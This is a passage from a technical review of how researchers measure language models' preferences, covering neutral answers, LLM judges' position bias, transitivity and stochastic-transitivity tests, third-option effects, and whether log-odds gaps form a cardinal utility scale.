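Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of the answer format on a much larger group of models. They started from 16 values that earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated preferences, they had 24 models compare pairs of values directly, in both orders and with five wordings. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as one about an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each action counted for or against the values behind it, depending on whether the model chose it.

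When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", the share of neutral answers in the direct comparisons ranged from 48% to 100%, and Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) mostly chose "depends". In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly picked an action, while versions of Mistral 3 with 8 billion parameters almost always gave neutral answers. All models used greedy decoding, so a rate of 100% shows only that a neutral answer was always the most likely one.

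The researchers then ranked the 16 values by each model's stated preferences and again by its revealed preferences. They compared the two lists with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The result depended on where they allowed neutral answers:

| Direct comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
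| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher in general, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the second row is evidence that neutral answers carry information. If models gave them at random, leaving out those pairs would discard data without making the remaining pairs better at predicting choices in the dilemmas. A model's stated preferences were evidently more meaningful on the pairs where it still chose one option over the other.

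The collapse in the third row can be explained by a lack of data. Both rankings excluded neutral answers, which left few decisive answers in some cases. The direct comparisons gave 1,200 answers per model, so at a neutrality rate of 95%, only 60 would remain to rank 16 values, which form 120 pairs. The dilemmas that still produce a decisive answer may also be unusual. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that a model's choices contradict its stated values.

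The same caution applies to a link with capability. Across 16 models with a score on a general capability index, the rankings agreed more closely for more capable models, but only in the format of the second row. The rank correlation in that format was 0.58 (p = 0.02), but the linear correlation was 0.42 and not statistically significant.

Mahajan and colleagues recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them. Davidson's model does this with a tie formula that contains the square root of each option's strength, so each tie enters the fit as half a win for each option. Two values that tie 90 times and win five times each would come out close together, consistent with those answers. This treatment suits "equal" but not "depends", because an answer of "depends" means that more context is needed and does not compare the two values.

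The study did not measure order effects, but it included each pair of values in both orders, and the models' answers are public. Another researcher could therefore count the reversals among the decisive answers without running a new experiment.

### Judges that may declare a tie

LLM judges provide more evidence, because some judging prompts allow a tie and others don't. Judging differs from choosing between portfolios, since one answer to a maths problem can be right and the other wrong. But the judges' order effects are similar, and researchers have measured them in many models.

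*Language Model Council* (2024) shows that judges who have to name a winner often reverse their verdict when the order of the responses is swapped. Twenty models compared responses to an emotional-intelligence task. On average, they chose whichever response came first in both orders for 30% of pairs, and whichever came second for 21%. The figures for GPT-4o were 47.5% and 1.7%. Discarding these reversed verdicts lowered the full council's index of bias towards longer responses from 0.54 to 0.35, so the remaining verdicts are not a random sample of all verdicts.

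The same work suggests that a reversed verdict is often noisy or arbitrary, especially when the judge can't declare a tie. A tie option might therefore make reversals rarer, but the verdicts alone wouldn't show whether the premium had shrunk or the judge was now declaring close pairs tied.

A judge's choices can still depend on the order of the options when it is allowed a neutral answer. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) lets judges answer "no preference" when comparing two solutions, because a forced choice between equally good or bad solutions would add noise. GPT-5 mini judged solutions to problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics contest. It chose the first solution in 35% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 had written both solutions, and in 68% when Qwen 3 (8B) had written both.

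The 35% is hard to interpret because, if the total includes neutral answers, a judge with no position bias could choose the first solution 35% of the time, the second 35%, and neither 30%. With the 68%, the second solution can have at most the remaining 32%, so the judge favoured the first position even though it could have abstained. Guan and Du did not run the judges without the neutral answer, so their figures can't show whether offering that answer reduced position bias.

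Averaging can make a position effect look like a tie even when the judge had the option of reporting a tie. *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for improving prompts in which GPT-4o mini compares two responses on a five-point scale, where 3 is a tie. The method asks for a rating in both orders, reverses the second rating and averages the two. A judge that answers 3 both times gets an average of 3. So does a judge that strongly prefers whichever response comes first, because it answers 5 both times and the second 5 is reversed to a 1. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) raises the same problem for Claude Opus, whose nearly even choices on questions of taste could reflect either real indifference or a tendency to choose the same position each time.

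Peng and colleagues also tried removing the graded scale and the correction for order, one at a time. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69.3% to 68.4% without the scale and to 68.5% without the correction. These accuracies measure the quality of the resulting prompts, not the size of the order effect.

A tie does not necessarily mean that a judge values two responses equally. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a judge score responses one at a time, and 67% of pairs received identical scores. The researchers then asked the judge to directly compare 3,662 of these tied pairs in which a reference standard preferred one response. It named a winner in 97.9% of cases and agreed with the standard 78.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The judge could therefore detect differences that its scores had hidden. A coarse scale caused many of the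 ties, so the result may not carry over to a judge that chooses "no preference" while looking at both responses.

In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and LLM evaluators across languages, the LLM made the opposite error, tending to pick a winner even when both responses were gibberish or contained false information. Yet when the researchers repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the options swapped, its verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. A judge that rarely reverses its verdict may therefore still fail to recognise ties.

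No published experiment appears to have measured choice-token probabilities for the same pairs with and without an indifference option. A researcher could do this with an open-weight model and the existing portfolio questions. They would ask about each pair in both orders, with and without the option, include some identical portfolios and some clearly unequal ones, and compare the premiums. Nearly all the indifferent answers should come from the identical portfolios, and almost none from the clearly unequal ones. If the share of indifferent answers is high for both, the model is choosing that option for some reason other than a tie.

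### What a neutral answer may mean

When GPT-4o answers "No preference" about two lives, it may value them equally. Training may instead have taught it a norm against ranking people by nationality. Or it may avoid taking sides whenever a question looks sensitive. These explanations predict the same answer for one life against one, so telling them apart requires other questions:

| Test | Equal value | Norm about nationality | Avoidance |
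|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lives against one, same country | Chooses the ten | Chooses the ten | Stays neutral |
| Ten lives against one, different countries | Chooses the ten | Chooses the ten or stays neutral | Stays neutral |
| One life against one, with home cities instead of countries | Stays neutral | May favour one side | Stays neutral |
| Log-odds of A against B, corrected for order | Near zero | May favour one side | May favour one side |

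The most useful thing to vary is the number of lives in each option. If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one should break the tie, and the model should choose the improved option whichever country it belongs to. A model that stays neutral between ten lives and one is either refusing the comparison or treating very unequal options as tied. *Randomness, Not Representation* kept one life on each side, so its results are consistent with every column of the table.

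Replacing countries with cities tests whether the neutral answer depends on a cue in the wording. The test is imperfect because a model can easily infer the country from the city and still apply the norm. Translation is a similar check, since equal valuation should survive a change of language. Forced choices often change with the language. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English changed eight models' choice shares by about 20 percentage points on average.

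When a model leans toward one option in a forced choice, this is weaker evidence of a preference than it may seem. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* gave five open-weight models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, descriptions of users who had no colour preference. When asked, the models correctly reported that the users had none. The researchers then changed only the user's attitude to risk and asked which of two colours the user would pick. Across 477 test cases about colour and other unrelated preferences, such a change moved the choice probability by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. When the description stated a definite preference, this happened in at most 3.6% of cases.

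In 1,237 of 1,240 comparable cases, the shift went in the same direction as when the description left out the unrelated preference. A likely cause is an association learned in training, such as one between taking risks and bright colours, that persisted despite the statement of neutrality. Similar associations could also explain GPT-4o's hierarchy of countries. The analogy is limited, because these models were answering for an invented user whom the prompt described as neutral.

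The lean still has consequences when a system has to act. In the same study, attaching irrelevant colour labels to investment funds changed the estimated effect of a user's risk attitude on the choice of fund by 25.5 percentage points, even though the models reported no colour preference. The neutral answer may better predict the behaviour of an assistant that can ask the user or decline to choose, but the forced choice is closer to the task of an assistant that must pick a fund.

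An "it depends" answer needs a different test, in which the researcher supplies the missing context. If the model's choice does depend on context, it should take a side once the prompt includes enough detail, and different details should lead it to different sides. The dilemmas in Mahajan and colleagues' study already contain far more context than a bare comparison of two values, yet the Mistral models remained neutral in almost all of them. Avoidance is a plausible explanation, but so is a tendency to choose one of the last two letters, which the study can't rule out because it kept the answers in a fixed order.

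## Tests of whether the gaps form a cardinal scale

A computer can fit utilities to any set of choice probabilities, even if the distances between those utilities are meaningless. Researchers therefore need tests that a mere ranking could fail. In the table, gap(a,b) is the log-odds gap in favour of a over b, with order effects removed:

| Test | Requirement | What a failure would rule out |
|---|---|---|
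| Transitivity | A model that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c | A ranking |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | The model then chooses a over c at least as often as a over b or b over c | A single utility scale with equal noise in every comparison |
| Third option | Listing an inferior option leaves gap(a,b) unchanged | A preference strength that depends only on a and b |
| Additivity | gap(a,c) = gap(a,b) + gap(b,c) | Reading log-odds directly as utility differences |
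| Outside measures | The gaps agree with prices, ratings or behaviour | Using the gaps to predict anything beyond similar choices |

A model that fails the first test does not rank its options consistently. If it passes that test but fails all the others, its ranking can still be consistent, but its log-odds gaps would be a poor measure of preference strength.

Gaps that add up satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles. The third-option test is separate, because gaps from two-option questions could add up perfectly and still change when the prompt lists a third option.

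### Rankings and plain improvements

Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity by asking about three portfolios in pairs, with a separate prompt for each pair. When a model preferred a to b and b to c, they checked whether it also preferred a to c. A model that answered the last question at random would pass half the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 86% of the time, and each of the other eleven models passed at least 95%. Chance may explain some of Haiku's failures, since they inferred its preferences from 25 sampled answers per question, and the less preferred option can easily get most of those answers when the preference is weak.

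All twelve models also preferred the better portfolio in every pair where one had both a higher return and a lower risk. For the seven open-weight models, this held under both reworded prompts. Transitivity was less robust, as the reworded sentences lowered Gemma 2's pass rate from 99% to 89%, and the compact prompt lowered Ministral's from 99% to 89%.

*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examined whether models would accept discomfort on a user's behalf in return for money or another benefit. Most of them tended to reject or undervalue options that were strictly better and had no downside. Rejecting such an option is a ranking error, which no choice of link function can fix.

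A low rate of cycles is weaker evidence than it seems. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) calculates how many cycles a Bradley-Terry model would produce if its options were equally spaced. Comparisons between options that are far apart almost never reverse their order, so the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of options, while the number of triples grows with its cube. Almost any ranking of several hundred options with moderate noise would therefore look nearly free of cycles. This applies to Mazeika and colleagues' low cycle rates, which came from 500 outcomes.

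Failures also matter more when the gaps are larger. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that under the Bradley-Terry model, the two possible answers to a question differ in log-probability by the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.2, the expected answer is only 1.2 times as likely as the reverse, so a reversal is very weak evidence against the ranking. With a gap of 4.6, the expected answer is about 100 times as likely. A cycle among three widely separated portfolios would therefore be strong evidence against the ranking, while one among nearly equal portfolios is ordinary noise.

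Repeating the questions and comparing the rankings tests whether the order is reliable, but not whether the gaps are. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, requires an average rank correlation above 0.80 between five runs. It also compares the rankings from four wordings of the question. A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps, so a model could meet this standard even if the gap between its top two films doubled from one run to the next.

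### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, whenever P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half,

P(a,c) ≥ max(P(a,b), P(b,c))

Davidson and Marschak's three-option test of human choices used almost the same condition. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also defines a stricter property, linear stochastic transitivity, under which P(a,b) = F(V_a − V_b) for some increasing function F. Any model with this property also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If choices clearly violate strong stochastic transitivity, then no model of this form is correct, whether F is logistic, normal or any other fixed curve.

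Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran this test on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 jokes by how funny they were, 50 pedestrians by which one a runaway car should hit, 50 US cities by population, and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each model was given every pair in both orders and with four wordings, and answered each version repeatedly at its default temperature.

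Chawla and colleagues measured failure as the average deficit over all sets of three items. Suppose a model chooses a over b with probability 0.70, b over c with 0.60, and a over c with 0.55. The last probability should be at least 0.70, the larger of the other two, so the deficit is 0.15. If it were 0.70 or more, the deficit would be zero.

A limited number of answers would produce some deficit even if the model had a single utility scale, so they built a null model to estimate how much:

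1. For each item, they calculated its average share of wins against the other 49.
2. They fitted a curve that predicts the choice probability from the difference between two items' shares. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls and equals one half when the shares are the same.
3. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve, with the same number of answers per pair as the real data.
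4. They checked how often a simulated deficit was as large as the real one.

The null model was rejected for nearly all combinations of model and task. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They then repeated the test separately for each wording and order, and every result was significant at the 5% level. The sizes varied enormously, however. The table shows how far the average deficit exceeded the null model's, taking the median over the eight combinations of wording and order:

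| Model | Pedestrians | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 0.086 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.078 | 0.017 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 0.092 | 0.063 |

An excess of 0.0002 has no practical importance, even if it is statistically significant. An excess of 0.09 means that the average shortfall in probability, across all triples including those with no violation, is nine percentage points larger than noise would explain.

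Even when the order is held fixed, a position premium can create violations. In half of the fixed-order tests, the item that came earlier in the dataset was listed first in every pair, and in the other half it was listed second. A position premium therefore favoured either the earlier item in every pair of a test or the later one in every pair. Suppose a premium of 2 logits favours the first position, and item a trails b by 1 logit and b trails c by 1. If a is listed before b and both are listed before c, the model chooses a over b and b over c with probability 0.73 each, but a over c with probability only 0.50, a violation caused entirely by the premium.

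The test that pools both orders avoids this problem, because an average over the two orders still rises with the true gap if the premium is constant, so its results are better evidence. Letter bias remains a possible cause, because the researchers drew two random letters for each pair of items and used them in every question about that pair. It is unclear from their description whether each item also kept its letter when the order changed. If it did, a model that favours one letter would favour different items in different pairs for reasons unrelated to their content. The researchers describe a check for this but did not run it.

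### One noisy scale or several orderings

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain the violations. Their null model is narrower than this conclusion because it assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison. Thurstone's more general model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, gives each option its own variance and can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

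Suppose a, b and c have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 0.5 for a and b but 3 for c, which is harder to judge. The model then chooses a over b with probability 0.92, b over c with probability 0.63 and a over c with probability 0.74. If the noise were equal for all three options, the last probability would be at least as high as the first. The utilities are still well defined, and a fit with separate variances could recover them from enough pairs. The raw log-odds, however, would make the gap between a and b look more than twice as large as the gap between a and c, when it is actually half as large.

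Chawla and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which a model has several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each answer. Suppose a model uses the ordering a, b, c in 60% of its answers and c, a, b in the other 40%. It chooses a over b every time, b over c 60% of the time, and a over c 60% of the time. This also violates strong stochastic transitivity, although each ordering is transitive.

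If this account is right, it damages claims about preference strength much more than claims about which option the model usually picks, which the pooled ranking would still predict. In the example, the probability of 0.60 reflects how often the model uses the first ordering, not how much more it values b than c. Both orderings could place the two options very far apart.

To test their explanation, Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores to each model's answers, with a chance of a coin-flip answer in each set. They summarised the result as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single set accounts for everything and rises as the weight spreads over more sets:

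| Model | Pedestrians | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 2.43 | 4.86 |

They flag the fit for Qwen 2.5 on pedestrians as unreliable. They tested the other fits on pairs they had left out, and the mixture usually predicted the answers as well as a single set of scores did, or better. Its advantage was largest for pedestrians and half-lives.

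The factual tasks show that several orderings need not mean several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models needed two or more orderings. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it could also affect choices between pedestrians.

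The mixture also can't explain all the violations. Gemma 4 needed only one ordering for the pedestrians but still had an excess deficit of 0.033, and OLMo 3 needed only one for the half-lives but had an excess of 0.077. Unequal noise is a plausible explanation for these cases. The fit uses only the number of wins in each pair, so it infers the orderings from patterns across pairs and can't show that the model used any of them in a particular answer. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the orderings and suggest looking for them in the models' reasoning or internal activations.

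### What a third option does to the gap

On Luce's model, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio, with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. They measured how much the log-odds gap between the original two changed, called this change D, and converted it into an index:

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

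The index is 1 if the gap stays the same. At an index of 0.5, exp(|D|) is 3, so the gap has shifted by ln 3, or about 1.1 logits, which is enough to turn even odds into three to one.

The twelve models' average indices ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 (a shift of 2.7 logits) to 0.920 for the smaller Llama model (0.2 logits). GPT-4o scored 0.301 (1.7 logits), and both Claude models scored about 0.50. The logit figures are lower bounds on the average shift, because averaging the index gives less weight to large shifts. For the closed models whose gaps came from sampled answers, sampling noise lowers the index, so part of their apparent shift may not be real.

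The index depends heavily on the scale factor, as dividing each shift by it shows:

| Model | Index | Shift in logits | Equivalent return, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
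| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

The index is a poor guide to which model has the most stable preferences. Gemma 4 has the worst index, but the irrelevant portfolio changes its trade-off the least when the change is measured in units of return. The same portfolio changes the trade-off of the smaller Llama model, which has the best index, by the equivalent of more than four percentage points.

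A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three copies of the smaller Llama model towards the same attitude to risk, with scale factors of 1, 2 and 4. The index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then 0.50. Part of this fall is arithmetic, since the index would still have fallen to about 0.80 if the shift had stayed the same in units of return. The rest reflects an increase in the effect of the third portfolio, from about 0.10 to 0.28 percentage points.

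Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable while their intensity is not. Both can be true, as in Gemma 4, where a shift of 2.7 logits would reduce a gap of 4.6 to 1.9 or increase it to 7.3. The model would still choose the same portfolio at least 87% of the time, but its measured preference would be less than half as strong after the reduction and more than 50% stronger after the increase. The shift can reverse the choice only when the original gap is smaller than 2.7.

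A researcher could still use gaps from two-option questions as a scale for such questions, but not as a fixed measure of how much more the model values one portfolio than the other, because adding an option that nobody should choose changes the gaps.

### Scale factors and the straight-line assumption

The fitted scale factors for the twelve models range from 0.039 logits per percentage point of return, in the smaller Llama model, to 1.482 in Gemma 4. The utility equation explained 89 to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps of the seven open-weight models. The equation gives each portfolio a single value and predicts each gap from the difference between two values, so this good fit is indirect evidence for a cardinal scale.

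The fit was much worse on the randomly drawn pairs, where the equation explained only 48 to 71% of the variation. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because these pairs tend to differ less than the ones Buchanan and Foster selected for precision, which leaves less variation to explain.

The scale factors changed too, and were higher for the random pairs in all seven models, by 7% in the smaller Llama model and by 25 to 47% in the others. A constant scale factor would be the same whichever pairs a researcher selects. The logit gap may rise less steeply as the utility difference grows, which would give widely separated pairs a lower average slope. If so, a gap of 6 logits stands for more than twice the utility difference of a gap of 3. The utility equation could also be wrong in a way that affects some pairs more than others.

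The estimated trade-off between return and risk, from which the scale factor cancels out, was more stable, changing by at most 12% between the two sets of pairs. It was less stable when the wording changed. Gemma 4's estimates under the three prompts stayed within 13% of each other, but the compact prompt cut Ministral's estimated risk aversion by more than half and removed almost all of it in the smaller Llama model. Every model still chose the better portfolio whenever one was better on both return and risk.

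### Adding gaps along a chain

The most direct test of a cardinal scale would be to measure gap(a,b), gap(b,c) and gap(a,c) in separate prompts and check whether the first two add up to the third. No published study appears to have done this with the logit gaps of a language model's own preferences. Buchanan and Foster already have the measurements, because their transitivity test includes all three gaps for each set of portfolios, in both orders. They used additivity only in training, where they penalised the fine-tuned models when gap(a,b) + gap(b,c) differed from gap(a,c).

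The closest Chawla and colleagues come to testing for a cardinal scale is a second measure of inconsistency, the "multiplicative cycle residual". They don't give its formula, but the name suggests that it measures departures from Luce's product rule, which is equivalent to requiring log-odds to add up. The residual exceeded the null model's in every combination of model and task. But the null model doesn't require log-odds to add up, so the excess shows only how much larger the residual was than a single curve of any shape would produce.

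*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) directly tests whether the gaps form a cardinal scale for human votes, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. For each pair of chatbots with at least three opponents in common, it compares the gap estimated from their direct contests with the gap estimated from their shared opponents. For example, if chatbot i leads a shared opponent by 1.5 logits and chatbot j leads it by 0.5, then i should lead j by 1. The two estimates use different votes, so noise in one does not carry over to the other.

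The study reports that the additive rule breaks down for similar models. It describes this with a multiplier for each kind of pair, which makes votes more or less lopsided than the difference in scores implies. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%. The gaps are sure to add up along a chain only if all three pairs have the same multiplier. People may find it easier to judge between similar answers, and language models may likewise give larger logit gaps to options that are easy to compare, such as two sums of money.

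A good overall fit can hide a large failure of additivity. Suppose gap(a,b) and gap(b,c) are both 1, but gap(a,c) is 1.2 instead of 2. The Hodge decomposition, which *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses, splits the gaps into a part that comes from differences in scores and a circular part. From a to b to c and back to a, the gaps sum to 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8, or 0.27 per step. Removing this circular part leaves gaps of 0.73, 0.73 and 1.47, which add up. The scores account for 94% of the gaps' sum of squares, even though the direct gap between a and c is 40% smaller than the two steps predict.

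The pattern of the failures would show whether the scale can be fixed. If the shortfall depends only on the sizes of the gaps, the link function is wrong, and a different one could turn the same probabilities into consistent utilities. If it depends on which options the model is comparing, the scale factor varies between pairs and no single link function will work. Logits have almost no sampling noise, so a modest set of options could distinguish these cases.

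### Two tasks in a row

Another test of additivity compares the rating of a sequence of two tasks with the sum of the two tasks' separate ratings. The experiment where GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks did this with twelve tasks: five creative or helpful ones, five seriously harmful ones, "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models first chose between single tasks and then between sequences of two. The researcher fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to both sets of choices, with "Do nothing" fixed at zero.

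The ratings correlated clearly but far from perfectly with the sums. For GPT-5 mini, a fitted straight line underestimated the ratings of sequences made up of the most disliked tasks and overestimated those of more neutral ones. Haiku rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of those tasks. If each task is worth more than doing nothing and their values add up, the sequences should be worth even more.

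The correlation is only modest evidence for a cardinal scale. Nearly half the tasks were seriously harmful, so a model that disliked sequences in proportion to the number of harmful tasks would produce much of the correlation. The departures from a straight line are not strong evidence against a cardinal scale, because this test checks whether the values of two tasks add together, which a cardinal scale does not require. For example, a person with cardinal utilities can value a second holiday less than the first.

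The effect of the response format is a more serious problem. The researcher asked the models single-task questions both in free text and in a structured format that made them name one of the two options. Every task's rating kept the same sign, so the same tasks rated better than doing nothing in both formats. But the sizes of the ratings changed substantially, sometimes by more than the confidence intervals could explain. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two disliked tasks, which accounts for some of the uncertainty. The researcher also suggests that free text gives a model more room to reason before it chooses.

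### Prices, ratings and behaviour

Researchers can also compare choice probabilities with a separate measure of the same quantity. This is easiest for factual questions, which have known answers. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 compare candidate molecules by properties such as solubility. The model's accuracy generally rose with the true difference between the molecules, which counts against a constant error rate. This shows that larger differences make choices more reliable, but it doesn't show that twice the log-odds means twice the difference. The task also measures judgement rather than preference.

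Asking a model for a number can measure a quantity at least as well as asking it to compare pairs. In *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025), GPT-4o judged how probable one statement was given another. Scores built from its pairwise comparisons correlated no better with the reference values than the probabilities it stated directly. The paper attributes this to noise in comparing unrelated passages, a difficulty preference studies share when they ask a model to compare, say, a pet parrot with the result of an election.

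A price does not depend on the unknown scale factor. *Cash or Comfort?* defines the price of an inconvenience as the amount of money at which a model accepts it with probability 0.5. The two sides have equal utility at that point, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves the price unchanged. For a stimulus at half the user's pain tolerance, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5, while GPT-4o began to accept at almost €150. Mixtral rejected any payment for the pain but accepted any payment for waiting another hour for a food delivery.

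Prices are sensitive to order effects, as are exchange rates between lives. They also apply only where a model will trade, and Mixtral would not trade for pain. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) similarly infers a model's willingness to pay from its choices.

Prices could also strictly test the gaps. Suppose a model accepts €5 for one discomfort and €50 for another. If its log-odds measure utility differences, the gap between the two discomforts should equal the gap between paying €5 and paying €50. If the first gap were 2 logits and the second 6, the scale factor would differ between discomforts and money, even though the model would rank both pairs correctly.

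Many comparisons between measures discard the distances between ratings. Mahajan and colleagues, for example, calculated numerical ratings for the 16 values from the models' choices in the dilemmas. They then converted the ratings to ranks before comparing them with the stated preferences, so their results concern only agreement about order. Mazeika and colleagues' lottery check does use distances, but it compares choices with other choices in the same format.

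*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether utility affects what models do. It fitted Thurstonian utilities to models' choices between outcomes and confirmed that each of the 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The models then entered a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. The task was the same each time, but the outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Judges compared the two pieces of work in both orders.

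If the utilities worked as incentives, models should produce better work for the outcomes they preferred. The paper's title reports a "utility-behavior gap" instead. The fitted utilities could still describe choices accurately, since a model could strongly prefer one outcome and still do its best work for both. But a large log-odds gap alone isn't enough to predict how hard a model will work for an outcome.

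## Strength, confidence and utility

Suppose a model prefers one holiday to another by 4 logits and one meal to another by 1 logit, after correction for order effects. It is tempting to conclude that the difference between the holidays matters four times as much to the model. That conclusion depends on several premises:

- A larger gap reflects a larger difference in value, not just an easier comparison.
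- The gap expresses a preference, not confidence about a fact.
- The scale factor is the same for both pairs, and for every model in the comparison.
- The preference belongs to the model, not only to a character it is playing.

To predict choices between gambles from the numbers, one must also assume that the utilities underlying the gaps determine those choices.

### Easy comparisons with little at stake

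Almost everyone offered $101 or $100 takes the $101 because the comparison is easy, even though only a dollar is at stake. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) separates three things that a choice probability could reflect: which option a person prefers, how intense the preference is, and how easy the options are to compare. A single utility function can represent all three only if more intense preferences always go with easier comparisons, and the choice between $101 and $100 is a counterexample.

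Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, use a version of the moderate utility model, which lets the noise differ between pairs. In their version, two options are easier to compare when the ratio of their difference in value to their dissimilarity, d, is higher. Comparisons are easiest when one option is better in some respect and worse in none. One of their examples uses phone plans. Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan Y costs $10.95 plus $4.45, and plan Z costs $32 plus $1.60. To put numbers on the ratio, suppose that a customer uses 10 gigabytes a month and that d is the difference in monthly fees plus the difference in data charges:

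| Choice | Difference in value | Dissimilarity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $101 or $100 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plan X or plan Y | $9.95 | $10.05 | 0.99 |
| Plan Z or plan Y | $7.45 | $49.55 | 0.15 |

Plan Z saves the customer more than seven times the extra dollar, but it is much harder to recognise as the better choice. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. Near-indifference between the options could not fully explain this gap.

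These experiments involved people, but Buchanan and Foster's portfolios would allow a similar test on language models. Buchanan and Foster estimated their utility equations only from pairs that required a trade-off between return and risk. The equations could also predict the logit gaps for pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. If the actual gaps were consistently larger than those of trade-off pairs with the same predicted utility difference, the logits would partly measure ease of comparison.

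The scale can still work within a set of options if every pair is about equally dissimilar. In that case d is roughly constant, and dividing by a constant leaves the ratios between utility differences unchanged. A set of city breaks that all differ in price, weather and length might qualify. Sums of money do not, even though they belong to the same category, because the pairs must involve similar trade-offs. More money is simply better, so the utility difference divided by d is 1 for $101 against $100 and also for $1,000 against $100.

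Unequal difficulty also can't account for every inconsistent choice. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that if difficulty behaves like a distance, choices must satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, which means that when P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half, P(a,c) must be at least the smaller of the two. GPT-OSS 20B's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman fail this test because the model strongly favoured the wrong option in the last comparison, given the first two, so some pairs being harder than others can't explain them.

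*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that win rates in human labels also reflect how easy a comparison is, rather than how much the difference matters. A response that corrects an obvious spelling error and one that corrects dangerous medical advice would each beat the uncorrected version in almost every comparison, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

In one of its experiments, labellers compared responses to three prompts and stated how much they would pay for each improvement. They then chose between two language models that differed only on those prompts. An algorithm that used the stated amounts favoured a model the labellers liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for an algorithm that used only which responses they preferred. Choices alone therefore leave out useful information about the strength of preferences.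 The experiment can't tell us how much of that information choice probabilities could recover, because the second algorithm did not have those probabilities.

### Confidence without a preference

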